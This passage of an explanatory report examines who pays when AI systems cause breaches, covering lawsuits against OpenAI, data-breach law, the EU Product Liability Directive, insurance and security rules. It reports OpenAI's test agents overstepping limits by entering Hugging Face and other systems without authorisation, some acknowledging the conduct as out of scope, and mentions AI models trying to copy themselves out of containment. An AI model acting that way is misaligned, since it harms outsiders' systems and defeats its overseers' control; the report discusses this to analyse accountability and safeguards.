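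Section 1714.46 also does not clearly settle whose knowledge counts in claims under the hacking laws, because showing knowledge is part of the plaintiff's case and not a defence. According to the complaint that Bot Mutiny describes, the research nonprofit METR found in an independent report on the Hugging Face attack that some agents' reasoning called their conduct "out of scope and unethical". A court would have to decide whether this means that OpenAI acted knowingly, or whether the plaintiff must show what OpenAI's employees knew.

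### What people get when their data leaks

American federal courts hear claims only from plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and someone whose Social Security number has leaked may not yet have lost anything. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 could not claim damages, because a risk of future harm was not enough.

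Lower courts have since disagreed about how to apply the rule to stolen data. Some accept the theft of a Social Security number as an injury if the thieves targeted it or misused other people's data from the same breach. Mercor says it has no evidence that anyone has used its contractors' data for fraud, and that lack of evidence could help it in court. A contractor who suffers fraud must still show that it came from this breach, but the same number may have leaked in an earlier one.

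The California Consumer Privacy Act avoids some of these problems by setting damages of roughly $100 to $800 per person when a business's poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data. If all 40,000 people in the first lawsuit against Mercor qualified, they could claim about $4 million to $32 million. Many probably don't live in California, so the real figure would be lower. The act applies to the business that held the data, so it would help Hugging Face's customers sue Hugging Face, but not OpenAI.

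Most large data-breach cases that survive these obstacles end in a settlement, which can cost the company a lot and still give each person very little. Surnow puts Equifax's legal settlements over its breach at $575 million to $700 million, or about $4 to $5 for each of the roughly 147 million people affected. Equifax offered up to $125 in cash to people who already had credit monitoring, but at first set aside only $31 million for this. That was enough to pay the full amount to 248,000 people, about one in 600 of those affected, and far more applied.

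Equifax also had to spend at least $1 billion on better security. That requirement may have helped future customers more than the payments helped past victims.

### Limits written into contracts

A direct customer has a contract to rely on, but the supplier usually wrote it. Contracts for online services commonly limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the past year. A company that pays $30,000 a year for an AI sales agent and loses $2 million in a breach could recover at most $30,000, or 1.5% of its loss. Delta is trying to get around such a limit by accusing CrowdStrike of gross negligence.

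These limits generally do not bind people who never signed the contract. A bystander can therefore sue for the full loss, but without a contract to sue under, the claim is subject to the rules on purely financial loss and often fails. A customer's claim is easier to prove, but the limits leave it worth little.

A business customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a higher limit on the supplier's liability for data breaches. A hospital group might manage this, but a small travel agency that accepts the supplier's standard terms online will not.

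### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim over the July attack, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, does not plan to sue. However, he told CBS he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them, according to the Independent Tribune.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued instead on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. He did not specify them in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes, but OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer.

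LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices but requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in principle, so LASST has a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

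Part of LASST's complaint against OpenAI bases a legal claim on the economists' idea of external harm. LASST argues that OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is itself an unfair practice, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST contrasts this with a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. In effect, LASST accuses OpenAI of asking others to pay for protection against a danger it helped create.

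The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California served a subpoena on OpenAI at about the same time, as part of a formal investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

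Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had been open about the problem, published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. But the state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

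Pusateri's other point was that every major AI developer has found the same problem. That would not be a complete defence in a negligence case, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

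Other plaintiffs want to stop or slow AI development:

- Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September asked a court to stop the company developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny.
- Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. They want a court to forbid any system more capable than the companies' best on that date. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of control problems much more persuasive than their case for such an order.
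- Fifteen states, not including California, have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the breach until it can show they are safe. They have not sued together, but say OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

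### Whether the money would reach the people harmed

Announcing the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But very little of the money at stake in these cases seems likely to reach Hugging Face, its users or the other organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered. LASST asks only for an injunction and its legal fees, not damages. California asks for several kinds of payment, each of which would go to a different recipient.

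The first is a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which goes to state and local government. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be about $200,000 if it counted each of the 80 or so times OpenAI lost control of its agents, or $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. Courts can also count misleading statements to consumers. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

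California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it is challenging. Courts call this disgorgement, and California's Attorney General has been able to seek it in unfair competition cases since 2024. The money goes into the Victims of Consumer Fraud Restitution Fund, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1366*. KQED explains in *California Beefs Up Protections Against False Advertising, Unfair Competition* that the state created the fund because companies that had cheated consumers often closed or went bankrupt before paying them back.

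The fund can therefore help victims, but not necessarily those of OpenAI's agents, because it was set up to repay defrauded consumers. An AI company whose servers an agent entered does not fit that description well. OpenAI's profit from testing a model it never sold would also be hard to calculate.

Restitution has a similar limit. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can make a company return money or property it gained through an unfair practice, but OpenAI did not gain the money Hugging Face spent on investigators. ChatGPT subscribers who relied on misleading statements about safety might get some of their fees back, although most lost nothing in the attack.

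Finally, a court can order OpenAI to end, or "abate", a public nuisance, sometimes at great expense. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case. The money was for removing hazards such as old paint from homes, not for compensating children whom the paint had already poisoned. An abatement order against OpenAI would probably require safer testing to protect outsiders in future, without compensating those already harmed.

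### The federal and European investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency can order companies to stop unfair or deceptive practices, but its power to obtain refunds for consumers has been much weaker since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that it could not use its usual court procedure to do so. The investigation may therefore change how developers test their models but not compensate anyone.

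The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like California's penalties, these fines go into public funds. The Commission may have to decide whether the act applies, because the act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market.

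### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets individuals claim compensation without proving carelessness. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old law unless a later change, such as a major software update, substantially alters them.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for a flaw in that software.

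A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. If a hacker exploits the defect, the hacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person.

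The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

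These rules are generous, but they cover only certain people and losses. Claims are limited to individuals, their heirs and anyone who takes over their claim, such as an insurer that has already paid them. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. According to the directive's introductory text, purely financial losses and privacy violations do not trigger liability by themselves.

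The table applies the directive to harms like those in earlier sections, assuming that a defect in a product sold in the EU from 2027 caused each one.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tampered AI model delays a patient's brain scan, and the patient suffers lasting injury | Yes | Physical injury |
| Attackers hijack a support assistant and delete someone's family photos | Yes | Destruction of personal data |
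| Attackers copy the same photos and publish them | No | Violation of privacy alone |
| A faulty update strands a traveller, who pays for a hotel | No | Purely financial loss |
| An agent wipes a company's customer records | No | The claimant is a company |

The directive would probably not have helped anyone after the Hugging Face attack, even if it had already applied. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service. The directive may therefore not cover containment failures during tests in which a developer has switched safeguards off.

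People whose data is leaked can bring a separate claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of one's data can be enough for compensation, even without proof of misuse. The case concerned data taken from Facebook, and the court suggested that about €100 might be suitable. European claimants therefore have to prove less than *TransUnion* requires, though the sums are small.

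The European Commission withdrew a planned EU companion law for people harmed by AI, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Companies, and people with purely financial losses, have to rely on contracts and national rules.

### What insurance covers, and why insurers are pulling back

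Cyber insurance can pay a company's own costs after a breach, such as investigators and lost sales. Liability insurance pays what the company owes other people, so a developer's policy helps outsiders only if the developer is liable to them. A developer that owes outsiders nothing has no reason to insure against their losses. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone is unlikely to make AI companies account for the harm they cause.

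Some insurers now refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a general liability policy, it does not have to pay for injury or property damage arising from generative AI. A hospital with such a policy might not learn of the exclusion until a patient sues over a chatbot's mistake.

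Insurers struggle to judge the risk because they often can't tell which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether it has safeguards, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment that applied the industry's nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI. It failed three of them and had trouble with five more.

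Insurers also fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year, and charges each $12,000. It collects $12 million and expects to pay out $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 600 years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and suffer their losses together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The average payout is the same in both cases, but the $1 billion year would ruin the insurer.

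AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. This makes funds available without bankrupting an insurer, provided the bond's terms cover the disaster that occurs.

### Whether insurance would make AI developers more careful

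Many people hope insurance will improve security as well as pay for damage. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The idea was that companies would improve their security to get cheaper cover, much as building owners install sprinklers.

Insurers lacked good data on cyberattacks, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, because companies did not report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could record that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting prices by a company's revenue and industry. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

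Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because AI systems change faster and are even harder to assess. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed incident reports, since plaintiffs could obtain them and use them against the insured company.

Pricing matters so much because a breach can cost outsiders far more than it costs the developer. In the budget example from the previous section, the developer loses $20 million and outsiders lose $160 million.

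| Developer's position | Loss it takes into account | Extra security it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Owes outsiders nothing, no insurance | $20 million | $1.0 million |
| Owes outsiders everything, no insurance | $180 million | $5.0 million |
| Owes outsiders everything, but has only $60 million to lose | $60 million | $2.5 million |
| Owes outsiders everything, and insurance covers 90% at a price that ignores security | $18 million | $0.9 million |
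| Owes outsiders everything, and the insurance price fully reflects its security | $180 million | $5.0 million |

In the fourth row, insurance pays the victims, but the developer buys slightly less security than it would if it owed them nothing. Liability with crudely priced insurance can therefore compensate victims without preventing breaches. Without insurance, as in the third row, small suppliers such as the company behind LiteLLM may be unable to pay for the damage, so they have less reason to prevent it.

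*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require it, but say insurers have struggled to check that customers use it properly. The two accounts are compatible if insurers are good at spreading a few simple measures but bad at judging a company's security as a whole. Even simple measures are worth having, since multi-factor authentication would have protected the owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts.

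Insurance for leading AI developers may also work differently from ordinary cyber insurance. An insurer that covers a single developer for hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to inspect it closely, which isn't true of an insurer with thousands of small customers. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers should be required to buy liability insurance because insurers would then risk their own money on their assessments. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has less to lose from being too lenient. Weil's argument depends on insurers being able to measure the risk, and there is little evidence yet that they can.

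Several new companies are trying to do so, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The Institute for Law & AI published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, who also raises the possibility that outside checks will become a box-ticking exercise.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports before harm occurs. Better incident reports would also help insurers set prices, so regulation and insurance may work better together than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. Until then, how much a victim recovers depends heavily on the type of loss.

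| Type of loss | Who bears it first | Route to recovery | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and repairing an intrusion | The company that an attacker or agent entered | Its own cyber insurance, or a claim under hacking laws | Proving that the agent's operator acted knowingly |
| Lost business when a supplier fails | The supplier's customer | Contract claim, or its own insurance | Limits on liability, and exclusions in the policy |
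| Lost income further down the chain | Workers and firms with no contract with the breached supplier | Negligence claim | Courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss |
| Leaked personal data, no fraud yet | The person in the data | Class action, or a GDPR claim in the EU | Proof of injury in US federal courts, and small payments |
| Fraud using leaked data | The person, or a bank that refunds them | Refund from the bank, or a class action | Connecting the fraud to one breach |
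| Time spent resetting accounts | Users | Class action | Each loss is too small to pursue alone |
| Injury or death | Patients and their families | Negligence claim, or the Product Liability Directive in the EU | Proving that the failure caused the harm |
| Deleted personal files | Their owner | Product Liability Directive in the EU, or a contract claim | The directive covers only newer products |
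| Attacks using a stolen model | The thief's victims | Negligence claim against the developer | Showing which model the attacker used, and that the developer was careless |

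## Security measures that protect outsiders, and the rules that require them

Victims recover so little after a breach that their best protection is usually the security the company already had. If companies took outsiders' losses into account, they would spend more on security and build their systems differently.

Suppose a firm sells an AI sales agent to 700 companies. If the agent's designer counts only the firm's own losses, they will concentrate on keeping intruders out. The cheapest design is then to keep every customer's access token in one store and request all of each customer's records, in case a later feature needs them. To account for the losses of customers and their clients too, the designer has to plan for an intruder getting in. They would divide the tokens among several stores, make them expire quickly, and request only the records the agent uses.

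### Why companies neglect measures that limit damage

Some security measures make a breach less likely, while others limit how far it spreads. In the earlier budget example, a breach costs the developer $20 million and outsiders $160 million, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of one. Suppose it can buy either of two further measures, each costing $500,000 a year.

| Measure | Effect | Developer's expected saving | Outsiders' expected saving |
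|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of logins | Halves the chance of a breach | $1 million | $8 million |
| Separate storage for each customer's data | Halves outsiders' losses and cuts the developer's own loss to $18 million | $200,000 | $8 million |

The developer would buy the monitoring but not the separate storage, although outsiders gain the same amount from each. Separate storage hardly reduces the developer's own loss, because it has to investigate, rebuild its computers and answer questions even if thieves take only ten customers' records instead of all of them. The figures are invented. A developer that expected to lose every customer whose data leaked would have a much stronger reason to separate the data.

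Measures that limit damage can also be slow to put in place. Choi treats defence spending as adjustable from one period to the next, but the severity of a breach as the result of how the firm has already arranged its data and access controls. A company can hire more people to watch for intruders this month, but dividing up a database that 50 programs already use may take a year. Staff also notice the inconvenience of such measures every day, while the benefit appears only after a breach.

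### Giving agents less access

Least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. This protects everyone whose records an agent could otherwise read, including a customer's clients who have never heard of the agent. It also makes the agent somewhat less useful to the deployer, because an agent with narrow access has to stop and ask a person when it gets an unexpected request.

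Setting up access for AI agents also takes engineering time. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. For a typical agent, 23% said handling logins and keys takes one to three days of engineering time, 27% said four days or more, and 32% did not know. At five days per agent, a company with 50 agents would need 250 working days, or about a year of one engineer's time.

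Choi's figure for agents with too much access comes from the same survey. In fact, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and most of them agreed only "somewhat". The figure reflects opinions, since nobody checked the agents' permissions. Aembit, which sells access controls for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access in their own systems is typically based on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request. In the second case, an agent that works for a finance director may be able to read everything the director can, even if its task is to book a meeting room.

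IBM's yearly studies of breached organisations link missing controls to breaches. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses it. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) covers 600 organisations. Of the 13% (about 78) that reported such breaches, 97% (about 76) had no AI access controls.

The 97% figure cannot show that the missing controls mattered, because nearly all the other organisations might have lacked them too. The next year's results allow a rough comparison. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one organisation in five had an AI-related breach, that 92% of those lacked proper access controls, and that 40% of all the organisations studied used such controls. If both questions about controls measured the same thing, about 4% of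 organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 31% of those without.

That gap is large, but access controls may not explain all of it. Organisations that have them are probably more careful in other ways too, and those that have just had an AI breach may judge their controls more harshly. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the percentages don't apply to companies in general.

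Access controls also have to cover the software around a model. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the most common causes of AI-related breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%).

### Making access expire

A short-lived access token expires after a set time, perhaps an hour. This protects the customers whose accounts it opens and anyone whose details are in those accounts. The Drift thieves were active for at least ten days, so tokens that expired within an hour would have forced them to keep getting new ones. Expiry helps much less if an intruder also controls the system that issues new tokens.

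The main drawbacks of short-lived credentials are lower reliability and extra engineering work. A program that must renew its token every hour, for example, stops working if the renewal system fails. In Baron's survey, 37% of respondents said their organisations replaced agents' credentials at least weekly, including 20% who said they did so continuously or for each use. Another 9% said their organisations rarely or never replaced them, and 33% did not know how often they did.

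### Separating customers' data

A supplier can divide its customers' data and tokens so that an intruder who gets into one part can't read the rest. If the firm with 700 customers divides them into 70 groups of ten, each with its own key, a thief with one key can read the data and tokens of only ten customers. The other 690 are protected even though they had no say in how the supplier stored their tokens.

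Storing each group's data separately costs more to run, and it makes some features harder to build, such as a sales forecast that learns from all customers' data. The separation also fails if one administrator's account can open every group's data. Suppliers often keep such an account because it makes repairs quicker, so a design meant to protect outsiders would require two people to approve its use.

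### Isolating tests

When a developer tests what an AI agent can do, isolation protects strangers who, like Hugging Face, don't know about the test.

An isolated test is less realistic. If an agent may need to look up a software manual, somebody has to make a copy for it and keep the copy current. The developer also has to be willing to stop testing. If OpenAI had paused its security tests for longer than two days in July, it would have delayed its own research, while much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face.

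Deployers need a way to stop agents too. In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents said they would disable the identity an agent uses, and 42% said they would shut down the computing environment it runs in. Another 7% had no clear way to cut off its access.

### Protecting model weights

Securing model weights protects anyone a thief might attack with a stolen copy, and the developer can't know in advance who that will be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also distribute an unrestricted copy widely.

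RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which have become a common reference. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
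| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in use for customers, eight independent layers |

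A developer can reduce the damage from an intrusion it failed to prevent by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives staff time to notice. But the same connection could still carry more than 300 pages of text a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

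The highest security levels are much more burdensome than the lower ones. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which would slow down research teams that work with the weights every day. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

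*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, describes what a developer would have to do to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. Computers that handle the weights would sit in a single building, and staff would have to move large files between sites on encrypted physical drives. Training one model across several data centres might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft doesn't yet include measures designed for AI models that try to escape, although many of the defences against spies would also help against such models.

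Even if a developer protected its model weights perfectly, its methods would still be exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

RAND notes that letting each organisation define its own security needs is reasonable when it bears most of the consequences itself, but becomes a problem when the rest of society also bears them.

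### Telling outsiders in time

An early warning about a breach protects people who can still act on it, for example by cancelling a token or freezing a credit file. Issuing the warning takes staff time, embarrasses the company and gives plaintiffs evidence. Early warnings can also be wrong, as Salesloft's first message to some Drift customers was.

The company also has to work out whom to warn. In Baron's survey, only 32% of respondents said their organisations could very clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's. A company that can't do this will struggle to list the systems its agents have entered.

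Laws on personal data already require organisations to warn people about many breaches. Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high. Every US state also has a notification law. Since January 2026, California has required notice to affected residents within 30 days, with some exceptions.

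Duties to notify people of a breach depend on who holds the data. Meta, for instance, had to notify the owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts. But if a developer's agent breaks into another company, the notification laws do not clearly require the developer to warn that company, and they don't apply if the agent reads only program code.

### What the newer rules cover

The European Union, California and New York have added rules that deal with AI or with software security more directly.

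| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline for the first report | Must it tell the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | No |
| | Death | 10 days | No |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | No |
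| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | Yes, if they use the product |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, and certain events tied to catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No |

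The EU code is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

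The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the security part of the code, has signatories decide which attackers they want to stop. They must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models trying to copy themselves to outside systems. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with years to work and up to $1 billion. A developer could therefore meet the code's minimum and still be an easy target for a major state.

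The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. The exemption makes sense for weights, because a thief would gain little from stealing them. But an exempt model can still have access to a hospital's records, and the commitment covers theft and misuse of the model, not the customer data connected to it.

Reports under the code must describe the harm and identify the victims, but they go to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. If the code had covered the intrusion into Australia's health data portal, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning about it in August. The code would not have required anyone to tell Australia, which learned of the intrusion on 10 September.

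The Cyber Resilience Act does more for users. A manufacturer must tell affected users what has happened and what they can do about it, though it doesn't have to warn bystanders. It must also give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The act covers products such as installed software and the online services those products need to work, but generally not services that run only online, as many AI chatbots do.

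California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Reports under the law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can keep them confidential.

SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline but the same threshold, so it probably would not require a report either.

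These AI rules would not cover many of the companies in the earlier incidents. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. Salesloft, Mercor and LiteLLM's maker don't build frontier models, so the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have required them to store tokens separately or warn anyone.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it covers ordinary suppliers and operators as well as leading developers. One of its principles concerns communication with people and organisations affected by an AI system, not just its users.

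### What leading developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for severe risks. All three base their strongest measures on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

- Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry.
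- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, concentrates on harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of ability in areas including cyberattacks.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, recommends security levels based on RAND's. It says the company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with.

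None of these versions sets a deadline for warning an outsider whose computers an agent has entered. They all predate the Hugging Face attack, and later revisions may include more commitments. The frameworks also contain little about smaller harms, such as the days a customer spends dealing with a stolen token.

SB 53 and the EU code require developers to follow their own frameworks. METR (2025) has published a template that combines the requirements of both, so a developer can use one framework in California and Europe. But developers still write the frameworks themselves and can revise them, although SB 53 makes them publish their reasons for any important change.

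### Outside audits and their limits

Customers and bystanders can't check whether a developer keeps its promises, because much of the evidence is secret for good reason. A full description of how a company guards its model weights, for example, would help thieves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts inspect this confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with company finances.

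They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. The first, which they recommend for all frontier AI, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For now, a developer might be able to hide a breach from its auditor.

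An audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, according to Brundage and colleagues. They therefore recommend continuous monitoring, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's test environment in April 2026 would have had to review it again after the warning signs in May.

Weil's objection to auditors paid by developers applies here too. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that checks the auditors. Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, so the proposal comes from people with a stake in its success.

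Auditors can also become a route for a breach, because they need deep access to the systems they check. A thief who broke into an auditor with several clients might learn how each of them guards its model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises. That would lower the risk to outsiders but leave fewer people able to spot a mistake.

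## How far should developers count harm to outsiders?

Separate storage, isolated tests and early warnings cost a developer money and mostly protect other people. How much a developer should spend on them depends on how far it should treat other people's losses as its own. Some legal scholars would make the developer pay for all of those losses. Others would limit its duty to harm it could reasonably have prevented, divide the duty among developers, deployers and users, or excuse the developer from part of the harm.

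### Paying for all the harm

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its system caused no matter how careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with dynamite, because debris can land in the wrong place even when the crew does everything right. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so some risk remains whatever precautions they take.

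Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues on economic grounds that it makes more sense to charge AI developers for harm after it happens. Weil thinks the risk of a model is hard to price in advance, but investigators can often trace the harm afterwards. With carbon dioxide, by contrast, a government can set a tax because it knows roughly how much damage each ton does, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular polluter. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas under negligence it can stop once it has adopted the established ones.

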